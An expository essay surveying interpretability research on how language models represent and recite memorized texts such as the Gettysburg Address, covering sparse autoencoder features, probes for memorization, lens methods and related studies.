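A more widespread way of dividing up activations is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a language model. Its first half, the encoder, turns a state h into a very long list of numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the state as a sum of directions:

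h ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Training favours an accurate reconstruction that uses few directions at once. Each direction f_i is a feature, and a_i is how active the feature is in that state. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of these networks for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. In these networks, a feature counts as inactive until it passes a threshold, which gives each feature a flat boundary that cuts activation space in two. The active side is unbounded, so it isn't a region in Benzon's sense.

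Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced the release in December 2025 and directed readers to an interactive demo on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features of open models. Neuronpedia lists a feature labeled "Gettysburg Address and speeches" at layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B-IT, roughly halfway through the largest of the models. It is one of about 262,000 features at that layer.

This label is the closest on the site to Benzon's phrase, but the feature's data point mostly to speeches in general. The feature's activation density is 0.034 percent, or about one token in 2,900. The page is based on 238,145 chat prompts of 512 tokens each, so if the density comes from the same prompts, the feature was active at about 41,000 tokens. The Gettysburg Address alone would have to appear in full more than a hundred times to account for that many.

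The page also shows which words the feature would make more or less likely if its direction fed straight into the model's output, skipping the later layers. "Speech" ranks first among the words made more likely, and the top ten also include "speeches", "exhort", "paragraph" and the Hindi words for "speech" and "address". Since the feature makes related words more likely in two languages, it probably represents an idea and not just an English spelling. The words it makes less likely include "Sessions", the Russian and Bengali words for meetings, and the Chinese word for interaction. The direction may therefore distinguish one person addressing an audience from people talking to each other. These lists are only a rough guide to the feature's real effect, because they leave out half the model's layers.

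Neither list contains "Lincoln", "Gettysburg", "nation" or "score". The speech's name appears only in the label, which another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote. According to Neuronpedia, this kind of label comes from a prompt containing the feature's ten strongest output words and 24-token stretches of text around the points where it was most active. Since "Gettysburg" is not among the output words, at least one of those stretches probably mentioned it. The stored page lists no activating examples, so there is no way to tell whether that stretch came from the speech itself or from another text that mentions Gettysburg.

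The labelling model may also have made a poor guess. The same model and method labelled other Gemma features "M" and "study what", and in one case the label was a long stretch of the model's own reasoning about what the label should be. For a feature of GPT-2 Small, a much older model, Neuronpedia has labels by two different models, one describing a topic, "references to presentations or speeches", and the other a single word, 'instances of the word "presentation."'

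Shafran and colleagues checked the site's feature descriptions more broadly. They took states from Llama and Gemma 2 and asked whether the description of each active feature had anything to do with the text at that point. On average, only 29 percent did, weighted by how much each feature contributed to the state. The autoencoders they tested were older than the one for Gemma 3, but the result is a good reason to distrust any label that comes without examples.

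### Features for other well-known texts

If models had separate features for famous texts, other texts should have them too. Several labels suggest that they do:

| Model | Label | Density | Strongest output words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-IT, layer 31 | Gettysburg Address and speeches | 0.034% | "speech" in English and Hindi |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 17 | references to political speeches and figures | 0.051% | "speech", "speeches", "address" |
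| Gemma-3-27B-IT, layer 16 | Shakespeare's play Hamlet | 0.008% | "Hamlet", then mostly unrelated words |
| Qwen2.5-7B-IT, layer 15 | Martin Luther King's "Dream" speech | 0.007% | Unrelated words and fragments of code |
| GPT-2 Small | references to the Declaration of Independence and related legal documents | 0.023% | "declaration", "declares", "declaring" |

The Llama feature, from Neuronpedia, closely resembles Gemma's Gettysburg feature, except that its label names no text. Its top ten output words are all forms of "speech" and "address". Finding such similar directions in models from two companies makes it more likely that training commonly produces a direction for speeches. It also suggests that the Gemma feature could have received a label like Llama's if the examples had been different.

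The best candidate for a feature tied to one work is the Hamlet feature on Neuronpedia. It comes from the same Gemma model as the Gettysburg feature and was active on about a quarter as many tokens in a prompt set of the same size and origin. Its top output words are "Hamlet" with and without a leading space. The King feature on Neuronpedia is just as rare, but none of its output words relate to the speech, and one is "UIBarButtonItem", a term from iPhone programming. Its label is based entirely on activating examples that the page doesn't show.

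The Declaration feature on Neuronpedia might respond to the document or only to the word "declaration". A second GPT-2 Small feature has a similar label, but it doesn't settle the question. According to Neuronpedia, it is in layer 1, an early layer where a state still depends heavily on the current word.

A model can write about a work without reciting it, so even a dependable Hamlet feature would not be the same as a region for the play's text. The word "Hamlet" is common in essays about the play but never occurs in the "To be or not to be" soliloquy. Similarly, Lincoln's speech doesn't contain the word "speech". A feature that mainly makes "speech" more likely could help a model identify a fragment's source, as Benzon's cue did, but it would do little directly to produce "Four score and seven years ago".

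### The genre reading, for now

Of the three readings of Benzon's phrase, a genre region has the most support here, though the support is modest. Llama's activation space contains broad areas for topics such as film genres, and both Llama and Gemma have features that favour words for speeches. But these speech features are directions rather than bounded regions, and nothing in the evidence for them depends on the speeches being famous. The evidence for regions is also weaker in the Gemma family, where the Gettysburg label was found. Gemma-2-2B's clouds mostly follow individual words, and Janiak and colleagues identify Gemma as the exception to their finding of stable regions. Neither study included the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that has the Gettysburg feature.

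A region for one text remains possible, since the samples were too sparse to reveal one and the labels are too unreliable to establish one. The clouds and the features both group states by a passage's topic or wording. None of this work compared a model reciting a passage with the same model discussing it, so it doesn't show whether recitation has its own state.

Because the weights and the autoencoder are public, anyone with suitable hardware could measure the Gettysburg feature on Lincoln's text, the county judge's obscure speech and the MIT licence to see whether its activation depends on genre. Testing Benzon's cue, "a fragment from a very well-known speech", would take more care because the feature responds strongly to the word "speech" and would probably activate on it whether or not a fragment came before it. A fairer cue would avoid that word, such as "something a president read out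 at a cemetery".

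## Whether different prompts for one text reach the same internal state

If a model has a region for the Gettysburg Address, prompts that quote different parts of the speech, or describe it without quoting, should all reach that region. No one seems to have tested this by examining a model's internal states for a famous text. However, researchers have changed the wording of well-known passages and checked whether models still recognize them, a behaviour that a shared region would help to explain.

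### Novels in ten languages

Translation changes nearly every word of a passage while keeping its content. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) matched about 3,150 passages from 20 English novels, including *Alice in Wonderland*, with their counterparts in published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations. They also machine-translated the English passages into six languages, among them Sesotho, Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they found no published translation of any of the books. They gave the passages, typically about 50 or 60 tokens long, to GPT-4o and a range of open models and asked for the title and author. An answer counted as correct only if both were right.

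About half of the passages name exactly one character. The researchers also tested these passages with the name masked, and separately asked the models to fill it in.

| Task | English original | Published translations | New translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and author, name present (average of all models) | 63.8% | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Title and author, name masked (average of all models) | 33.6% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
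| Title and author, name present (GPT-4o) | 92.3% | 83.4% | 69.4% |
| Supplying the masked name (GPT-4o) | 38.6% | 19.7% | 6.3% |

Lucky guesses can't explain these results, because accuracy was close to zero on books from 2024, which were probably not in the models' training data. But much of the recognition across languages depends on names. "Alice" looks the same in many languages, and a model can identify the title from that name alone. With the names masked, average accuracy on the new translations fell by more than four fifths. Passages that never had a name gave similar results, so the masking itself did not cause the drop. Machine translation into these languages is imperfect, and a careful human translation might have given a higher figure than 6.7 percent.

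Word order mattered much less than names. When Srivastava and colleagues shuffled all the words in a passage, accuracy fell by 6 or 7 points for the published translations and by 3 to 8 points for the new ones. A model can therefore often identify a book from the words a passage contains, in any order.

Supplying a missing name is closer to what Benzon called locating, since the model has to work out who belongs at that point in the book. GPT-4o did this far less often than it named the book, but the comparison is not quite fair. The model had the character's name when it was identifying the book but not when it was filling in the blank, and a model that predicts from left to right is rather poorly suited to filling in blanks.

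The question about title and author also works as a topic cue, because it implies that the passage comes from a book. Every prompt included it, so the results can't show how much it helped.

### Speeches with the typography changed

In an older experiment, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues kept the words of famous speeches and changed only how they looked (*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). They used the website American Rhetoric's list of the top 100 speeches, which covers the twentieth century and so leaves out the Gettysburg Address. They gave the first 100 words of each speech to two versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, and compared the next 50 words each version produced with the real ones. They counted a continuation as memorized if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap in short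 runs of words on a scale from 0 to 1. They did the same with 42 open-source software licences.

| Form of the prompt | Speeches continued, original GPT-3 (of 100) | Speeches continued, second version (of 100) | Licences continued, original GPT-3 (of 42) | Licences continued, second version (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 | 12 | 23 | 30 |
| All spaces doubled | 1 | 6 | 8 | 25 |
| All lower case | 14 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
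| All capitals | 0 | 3 | 1 | 13 |

The models continued in the style of the prompt, so a prompt in capitals produced capitals. Text in capitals splits into different tokens, and more of them. In the three cases where the second version succeeded, it must have done something more flexible than replaying a fixed sequence of tokens, unless those speeches also appear in capitals on the web.

On the other hand, doubling the spaces cut the original version's successes from 20 speeches to one, though a human reader would barely notice the change. If every recognizable form of a speech led to a region from which the model could recite it, extra spaces should have done little harm. They may have kept the model out of such a region or disrupted the recitation after the model got there. Ippolito and colleagues did not ask the models to name the speeches, which would have helped distinguish these possibilities.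 Both models are long out of date, and the differences between them suggest that the effect of typography depends heavily on training.

### One answer by several routes

Suppose a model answers "Gettysburg" to Lincoln's opening words, to a Spanish translation of them, and to a description of the ceremony at the cemetery. The three prompts may lead to the same internal state, but the model might also have learned three separate associations that share only the output. The results for novels make separate associations quite plausible, since a model can identify a book from a character's name in one version of a passage and from the exact wording in another.

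At the last layer, the states have to come together to some extent whichever explanation is right. The model gives each token w a score by multiplying the final state h by a fixed list of numbers, u_w. Leaving aside a normalization step, and treating "Gettysburg" as one token, every final state that makes "Gettysburg" the most likely next token satisfies

u_Gettysburg · h > u_w · h for every other token w.

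If two final-layer states both make "Gettysburg" the most likely next word, so does every point on the line between them. These states therefore form a single wedge of activation space, and any model that can produce the word has one. Finding several prompts in the same wedge would only show that they get the same answer. To support Benzon's conjecture, the states would have to converge in earlier layers, and changing them in those layers would have to change the answer.

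### States that carry information about later text

An earlier state can only do this if it carries information about more than the next token. *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) tested this at paragraph breaks. A break is two newline characters, often a single token, and has no topic of its own. The researchers found that patching in activations from another text at that token transferred significant information about the context of the paragraph that followed.

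A similar experiment on the Gettysburg Address would save the model's internal state at the end of a request for the speech and insert it at a paragraph break in an unrelated text. If the model continued with a paragraph about the Civil War, the state would have carried the topic, but if it wrote "Four score and seven years ago", the state would have carried enough information to select that specific speech.

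Probes can also read some properties of a whole response before the model has written any of it. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, studied four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. They saved the states that each model computed from a prompt, let the model respond, and trained small networks to predict six properties of the response from those states:

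- its length
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which of four animals a story would feature
- which of five answers the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether it would agree with true statements and disagree with false ones

They used 60 percent of the prompts for training, 20 percent to choose settings and 20 percent for the final test. The predictions were more accurate than chance for all six properties, including when the test prompts came from a different dataset. The animal and the chosen answer were easiest to predict from later layers, while length was easiest to predict from the middle layers.

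The models always picked the most likely next token, so each prompt fully determined its response. The probes show that a small network could read some information about that response from the model's states. Dong and colleagues didn't test whether changing those states would change the response.

They applied two of the probes, for the animal and for correctness, at later points in the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose near the end. They take this as a sign that the model plans at the start, concentrates on local wording in the middle and returns to the plan later. But they had trained the probes on states at the end of the prompt, so the dip could also mean that the model represents the same information differently while writing. Either way, a region defined by states at the end of prompts that ask for the Gettysburg Address might not contain the model's states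 halfway through reciting it.

Specifying a passage's topic takes much less information than specifying its words. Choosing one animal out of four takes two bits, and picking one famous text out of a thousand takes about ten. If a model that had not been trained on the Gettysburg Address needed four bits for each of the speech's roughly 300 tokens, the wording would take about 1,200 bits. An internal state for the speech wouldn't need to contain all this, since the weights could supply the words. Researchers who looked for a trigger state that encodes a whole memorized sequence did not find one.

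Dong and colleagues also prompted the models to estimate the length of their own responses. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and the instruction-trained models' estimates were only slightly better. Yet probes could predict the lengths from the models' internal states, so a model's states can contain information that is missing from its answers. When ChatGPT's reply to "fought here have thus" was a request for more context, its activations may already have contained information identifying the speech.

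### A lens for unspoken words

Researchers can use the Jacobian lens to look for such a name before the model writes it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed this method and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

A small change to the state at a middle layer changes the last-layer states at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in a last-layer state changes for a tiny change in each number of the earlier state. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

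J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over passages and positions, with t′ ≥ t

Here ℓ is the layer, t is the position of the change and t′ is the position where its effect appears. To read a state h from layer ℓ, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the model's own normalization step, W_U is its fixed table for turning last-layer states into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to any one context. Neuronpedia's lists of output words for features leave out the later layers altogether, whereas the lens puts an average of those layers in their place.

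One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has its own direction in the lens, and Gurnee and colleagues swapped the state's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant". Sonnet 4.5 then answered 6 instead of 8. Swaps like this produced the answer that matched the swapped-in word for 70 percent of 50 such prompts.

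Another experiment comes close to the sharing test. The researchers collected prompts that implied an unspoken idea, such as China, through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the resulting states and subtracted the average for all the ideas, which left a direction common to the prompts for China. They split this direction into two parts, a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance. Swapping the lens part for that of another idea changed the answer to fit that idea in 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder worked in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when they also held the lens part fixed.

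So differently worded prompts can reach a shared internal component that affects the answer, at least when the answer is a simple fact. If this is also true of famous texts, two prompts for the Gettysburg Address might produce activations that are far apart overall but still share the small component that leads to the name. Shafran and colleagues fitted their clouds to whole states, so the clouds could easily miss such a component.

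Some evidence also suggests boundaries between internal states. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the country's input with a blend of two countries. As they changed the blend, the state in the early layers moved gradually from one country to the other. From a little over a third of the way through the model, the state stayed close to one country's state and then switched abruptly to the other's. This resembles the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues reported, but the experiment by Gurnee and colleagues tested only single words.

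### Naming a text and continuing it

The lens results also give a reason to separate naming a text from reciting it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". The swap changed the model's answer from Spanish to French when they asked for the language, and from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer about the language and had almost no effect on continuation.

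If texts work like languages, a model could continue "fought here have thus" with "far so nobly advanced" without using any representation of the Gettysburg Address. It would need one only to name the speech, so a region that helps the model name the speech might not help it recite the text.

Some information appears in the lens only when the task calls for it. When Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked it how long the lines were, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same passage. The name of Lincoln's speech may likewise have been inaccessible until Benzon's cue made clear that he wanted a source.

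To check this in a model with accessible activations, a researcher could apply the lens to four prompts: a fragment alone, the fragment followed by Benzon's cue, the fragment followed by "Which text is this from?", and the cue alone. If "Gettysburg" or "Lincoln" ranked high before the model wrote either word, the name would be internally available. The cue and the question follow the fragment, so they cannot change the states at the fragment's words, whereas the instruction in Gurnee and colleagues' line-width experiment could affect the states throughout the passage.

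The cue "a very well-known speech" might alone bring up several famous speeches at once, and the fragment could help select one. In a similar case, Sonnet 4.5 read a list of 80 related words, such as animals, and nearly the whole list appeared in the lens after it had read the first few words, including words it had not yet read. Swapping "Gettysburg" for another speech's name in the lens would test whether the model uses what the lens shows.

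The basic lens covers only single-token words, and "Gettysburg" may not be one in a given model. For longer names, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write short passages that lead up to a word, averaged the model's states at the ends of those passages, and adjusted the average to bring out what distinguishes that word from others. When they used this "template lens" to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, the model gave the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker* as German. An average state for "Gettysburg" could be a first guess at the centre of a region, although passages about the battle or the town would also contribute to the average.

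None of these experiments had a model recite a memorized text. In the closest test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Inside a quoted speech, this replaced a prediction that depended on the speech's historical setting with a more generic one. The model might have memorized that speech or worked out a suitable word from the context. At most positions in ordinary text, the removal changed predictions much less than it did in multi-step reasoning. It also left scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions almost unchanged, but performance on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Reciting a speech resembles both ordinary continuation and unaided recall, so these results don't settle whether a model could still do it after the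 removal.

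## A signal that separates memorized text, and its response to a cue

A recitation state would appear whether a model was reciting a speech or a software licence. The best evidence for one comes from *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, a preprint by Eduardo Slonski on Pythia 1B, a small open model with sixteen layers, numbered 0 to 15. Slonski looked for activations that separate passages the model has memorized from similar passages it has not, then tested whether a cue much like Benzon's changes them.

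### A hundred passages and their partners

Slonski collected texts that Pythia was likely to have memorized, such as speeches, Bible passages, pledges, anthems, nursery rhymes, licences and legal disclaimers. He ran each one through the model and kept the 100 whose words it predicted correctly with very high confidence. He then matched each of these with an unmemorized text of similar style and length, pairing speeches with speeches, for example. Without this matching, any difference in the activations could have come from the kind of text, since models memorize more old speeches and legal notices than product reviews.

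He then labelled the tokens by hand. If the model had memorized only part of a sample, he used only that part. When a word was split into several tokens, he kept only the last one, because a model can predict "ffe" after "gira" without having memorized the passage. He took at most 100 tokens from each sample so that a long text such as the US Constitution wouldn't dominate. The final set had 10,000 tokens, half of them memorized.

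To rank the model's activations by how well they separated the two halves, he used Cohen's d, which measures the distance between two averages in units of the typical spread:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD_pooled

SD_pooled = √( ((n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

M₁ and M₂ are the activation's average values on memorized and unmemorized tokens, SD₁ and SD₂ are its standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens. Slonski treats a d of 1 or more as an effective separation, which is a lenient standard. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold halfway between the averages sorts only 69 percent of tokens correctly when d is 1. Sorting 99 percent correctly requires a d of about 4.7.

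Each layer has an attention mechanism and a block of neurons that process one token position at a time. The activations of some of these neurons separated the groups better than any other type of activation. At layer 10, the neuron with the highest d classified 99 percent of the tokens correctly.

Slonski illustrates the separation with the values of neuron 6181 in layer 10 for two speeches, using −1.3 as the dividing line. The values are mostly below that line for the first sentence of the Gettysburg Address and above it for a passage from Barbara Bush's 1990 commencement address at Wellesley College, which begins "At the end of your life, you will never regret". Bush's speech is also fairly famous, so the neuron seems to respond to whether this model has memorized a speech, rather than to speeches or famous speeches in general. Two passages couldn't establish this alone, but Slonski ranked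 the neurons on 100 pairs, and the memorized samples included licences and rhymes. A recitation state should produce this pattern for the Gettysburg Address, the county judge's obscure speech and the MIT licence.

### From one neuron to a probe

A model is usually confident when it recites, so an activation could separate the two groups just by tracking confidence. Slonski found that activation 1668 in the residual stream does this. At layer 13, it had a correlation of about −0.7 with the probability of the model's top prediction. It is also low when the model copies something from earlier in the prompt or retrieves a fact. To avoid relying on a signal like this, he added examples of repetition, fact retrieval and pattern matching, all labelled as not memorized. The most reliable neuron after these checks was 1857, also in layer 10.

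He used neuron 1857 to label about 400 million tokens from SlimPajama, a public collection of training text, leaving out code. He kept only runs of at least ten tokens on the same side of the threshold, collected a million tokens from each side, and trained probes on them. The probes classified 99.9 percent of the test tokens correctly, and accuracy was already very high at layer 3.

The 99.9 percent figure mostly measures how well a probe can reproduce labels that came from a neuron, because Slonski did not check whether the model could recite each passage. He also acknowledges that the memorized tokens tended to come from particular sources, such as books and licences, while the others could come from anywhere. When he tested the probe on memorized and unmemorized passages from the same kinds of source, accuracy stayed close to 100 percent. He doesn't say whether those passages were separate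 from the ones he used to choose the neuron.

The signal can also be strong when the model predicts badly. Slonski examined 1,000 sequences that the probe classified as memorized even though the model's predictions were poor on average. In 79.2 percent of them, a few badly predicted tokens caused the poor average, often because the text was a reused template with a new name filled in. Another 18 percent were disclaimers and calls to action such as "Click here to", which he doesn't consider truly memorized. So the signal may partly reflect how much a passage resembles text the model has memorized.

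Texts that were merely in the training data produce a less clear signal than memorized ones. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish a model's training texts from new ones. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their best result was 0.78, for Qwen2-7B. For a second open model, Tulu3, the best results on two sets of texts were about 0.55 and 0.61. The models and texts differ from Slonski's, but the gap makes sense because a model learns few of its training texts word for word, and a recitation state would cover only those few.

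### "Here is a very famous speech"

In the closest existing test of Benzon's conjecture, Slonski tried to make unmemorized speeches look memorized by placing sentences or passages before them. He averaged the probe's output over the first 20 tokens he considered reliable. An output of 0 means not memorized and 100 means memorized.

| Text placed before an unmemorized speech | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
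|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 53.9 | 32.3 | 14.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| "Here is a text" | 63.8 | 46.1 | 30.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Here is a very famous speech" | 67.6 | 61.6 | 53.2 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| "Here is a passage from the Bible" | 85.9 | 65.7 | 58.4 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Five memorized speeches | 87.5 | 71.3 | 76.4 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| Five unmemorized speeches | 44.8 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

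The speech cue had a large effect in the early layers. At layer 5 it raised the average for unmemorized speeches from 14.3 to 53.2, although the words "Here is a text", which mention neither fame nor speeches, account for 16 points of that rise. Memorized speeches averaged 82.6 at the same layer with no cue, so the cue moved the unmemorized speeches more than half of the way to the memorized level. By layer 9 it moved them only about 8 percent of the way, and by layer 15 about 1 percent.

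The Bible cue raised the signal slightly more than the speech cue, even though every passage was a speech. Five unmemorized speeches made the genre obvious but lowered the signal. Both results are evidence against a genre region causing the signal. The signal rose in response to a hint that the coming text was of a kind models tend to memorize, whether or not the hint was accurate.

A natural interpretation is that the early layers depend heavily on the setting, while in later layers the speech's own words matter more and cancel the cue's effect. Slonski reports that the model's predictions barely changed, even after five memorized speeches, when the average at the last layer was still 25.1. In that condition the probe's output usually dropped to 0 after the first 20 tokens. A cue can therefore move a model's state some way toward the states that go with recitation without causing it to recite.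 But the model was almost certain not to recite these speeches whatever the cue, because its weights do not contain their words.

Misleading cues had just as little effect on speeches that Pythia had memorized. Slonski measured the model's loss on these speeches, defined as the average of −log P over the correct tokens. Without any cue, the loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 percent for a correct token. It stayed at 0.15 after "Here is a random text" and was 0.14 after a sentence naming the wrong source. Putting the speech in the middle of an unrelated book raised the loss to 0.66, or a typical probability of 52 percent, although the probe's output at the last layer fell only from 98.6 to 89.9.

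Starting a recitation may also require something different from continuing one. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied GPT-Neo-125M, a very small open model, using 4,047 Wikipedia passages it could continue perfectly for 50 tokens. They shortened each prompt until the model no longer followed the original, then searched for the internal connections that determined whether it followed the text or diverged. The connections involved in starting a recitation also affected whether it continued, but those involved only in continuing worked poorly for starting one.

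Lasy and colleagues also found it much easier to stop recitation than to cause it. They identified 14 connections from the Wikipedia passages and tested them on computer code. Disrupting those connections cut the share of correctly recited tokens from 77.6 to 10.2 percent, while using them to restore recitation raised it only from 9.9 to 12.8 percent. If Pythia works similarly, raising Slonski's signal might not be enough to start a recitation, even of a text the model knows. Slonski used the probe to suppress recitation, which is the easier direction.

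### Why Benzon's fragments are a different case

Benzon gave ChatGPT about four tokens from the middle of a speech it had memorized. Slonski gave Pythia the openings of speeches it hadn't memorized, and measured over 20 tokens. A cue can make little difference with that much text, because the words alone are enough to tell whether the speech is memorized, whereas a four-token fragment is too short for that.

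A simple calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose a system has to decide whether some words come from a text it has memorized. By Bayes' rule,

odds after reading the words = odds before reading them × P(words | memorized text) / P(words | other text)

A cue changes the first term on the right. Suppose it multiplies the odds by seven. If the odds after 20 tokens of an unfamiliar speech would be 1 to 5,000 without the cue, they become 7 to 5,000 with it, a probability of about 0.1 percent. If the odds after "fought here have thus" would be 1 to 5 without the cue, they become 7 to 5, or 58 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that a language model combines a cue and a fragment this way, but they illustrate how a cue could have no noticeable effect in Slonski's experiment and still change the result in Benzon's.

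Slonski's cue also came before the text, so unlike Benzon's, it could affect the activations at every word. If cues work by changing how a model processes the fragment, putting the cue first should help more.

Pythia's weights are public, so a researcher could test this directly. They would first check that the model has memorized the middle of the Gettysburg Address as well as the opening. They could then put "Here is a very famous speech" before "fought here have thus", measure the probe's output at "thus", and calculate the probability of "far so nobly advanced". "Here is a text" would serve as a control for the cue, and four-word fragments of unfamiliar speeches as a control for the fragment. If the cue raised the signal into the late layers and made the continuation more likely only for Lincoln's words, that would be good evidence for a recitation state that a topic cue can activate.

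### Reciting words and recalling facts

Other researchers have reported a single direction that separates memory from reasoning, which sounds like a broader version of the same signal. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: LLaMA3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and OLMo2-7B. They compared the models' states at the end of two kinds of question. A reasoning question might ask for the value of (5 + 2) × 3, and a memory question for the capital of the United States. At each layer, the direction is the difference between the two average states:

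r = (average h for reasoning questions) − (average h for memory questions)

The questions came from six datasets covering general knowledge, school mathematics, Chinese humanities and other subjects. GPT-4o scored each question in a large set of mixed exam questions from 0 to 1 for how much reasoning it required. These scores correlated with the questions' positions along the direction, with rank correlations of 0.840 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.752 in Mistral.

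Hong and colleagues also changed the models' answers by adding a multiple of r to the models' states. They pushed the states toward reasoning for reasoning questions and toward memory for memory questions, and tuned the strength on separate examples. On the exam questions that rely on memory, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy rose from 41.1 to 48.3 percent, and Gemma's from 37.5 to 50.1 percent. The gains on PopQA, a set of questions about individual facts, were only 0.8 to 2.2 points.

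It is less certain what the direction represents. It could partly reflect the presence of numbers, because GPT-4o was instructed to add 0.5 to the score of any question that contained them. Three of the researchers scored 100 questions themselves and largely agreed with GPT-4o, but they followed the same instructions.

Vocabulary is another possible explanation. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 factual questions of similar length in Qwen3-0.6B, another small open model. One direction separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but a classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 0.991. The direction also changed with training. After reinforcement learning, the direction that separated the two groups had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the original, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.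 This is a problem for methods like the one in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026), which computes such a direction once and keeps it fixed throughout training. A region found in a base model might also lie elsewhere in the chat model built from it.

Even if the direction represents memory, it is memory for facts. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, test factual memorization by asking a model about facts it has encountered only in documents. A model can answer these questions without being able to continue any of the documents word for word, and training that encourages one ability may not encourage the other. When the researchers trained models on invented events, compact lists of facts improved the answers least, and documents in varied styles helped more. The web contains many near-identical copies of the Gettysburg Address and many differently worded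 accounts of it, which favours both verbatim and factual memorization.

Reciting text and recalling facts seem to share some of the model's weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited the weights of OLMo-2 7B to suppress recitation. The edit also made the model worse at recalling facts, but not at finding them in a text supplied with the question. Merullo and colleagues place fact recall between recitation and reasoning, because a model can use the fact that Paris is the capital of France in sentences it has never seen, while a recited passage has to keep its wording.

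Benzon's prompts involved both recalling a fact, to name the source of "fought here have thus", and reciting, to quote the speech up to "so nobly advanced". Slonski deliberately excluded fact retrieval from his signal, and Hong and colleagues did not ask their models to recite anything, so neither result covers the whole exchange. If the cue worked by helping ChatGPT retrieve the name, a signal like Slonski's could have stayed low until the model began to quote Lincoln.

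## What a probe can show, and how to probe for a region

A researcher may learn almost nothing from a probe that perfectly separates a memorized text from an unmemorized one. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes on one text of each kind, and the probes were 100 percent accurate on every model they tried. But the two texts contain different words, and a model's state carries traces of the words it has just read. A probe can distinguish the MIT licence from another legal notice by detecting one of those traces, whether or not the model has memorized either text.

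A probe for a Gettysburg region could fail in the same way. If its training examples were Lincoln's opening sentence and a sentence from the county judge's obscure speech, it might detect only the word "score". The sharing test guards against this by using differently worded prompts.

### Testing on a text the probe has not seen

Rupa and Andy wanted to find out whether a model still represents a text internally after it has stopped reciting it. They took texts that a model had memorized, such as software licences, and wrote two paraphrases of each in a similar style. For the MIT licence, which begins "Permission is hereby granted", the paraphrases begin "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions" and "Authorization is hereby withheld". They placed each text after 24 different neutral openings and recorded the model's state at the last token, at every layer.

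They then held out one text and its paraphrases, trained a probe to separate the remaining originals from their first paraphrases, and tested it on the held-out original and its first paraphrase. They repeated this for every text and averaged the results to get an accuracy LOO_true(d), where LOO stands for "leave one out" and d is the layer. The probe could not succeed just by learning the words of one text, because it was always tested on another.

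It might still succeed because any two sets of texts are somewhat different. To measure this, Rupa and Andy repeated the procedure with the first paraphrases against the second ones, none of which the model had memorized. This gave a second accuracy, LOO_pure(d), which they subtracted:

g_d = LOO_true(d) − LOO_pure(d)

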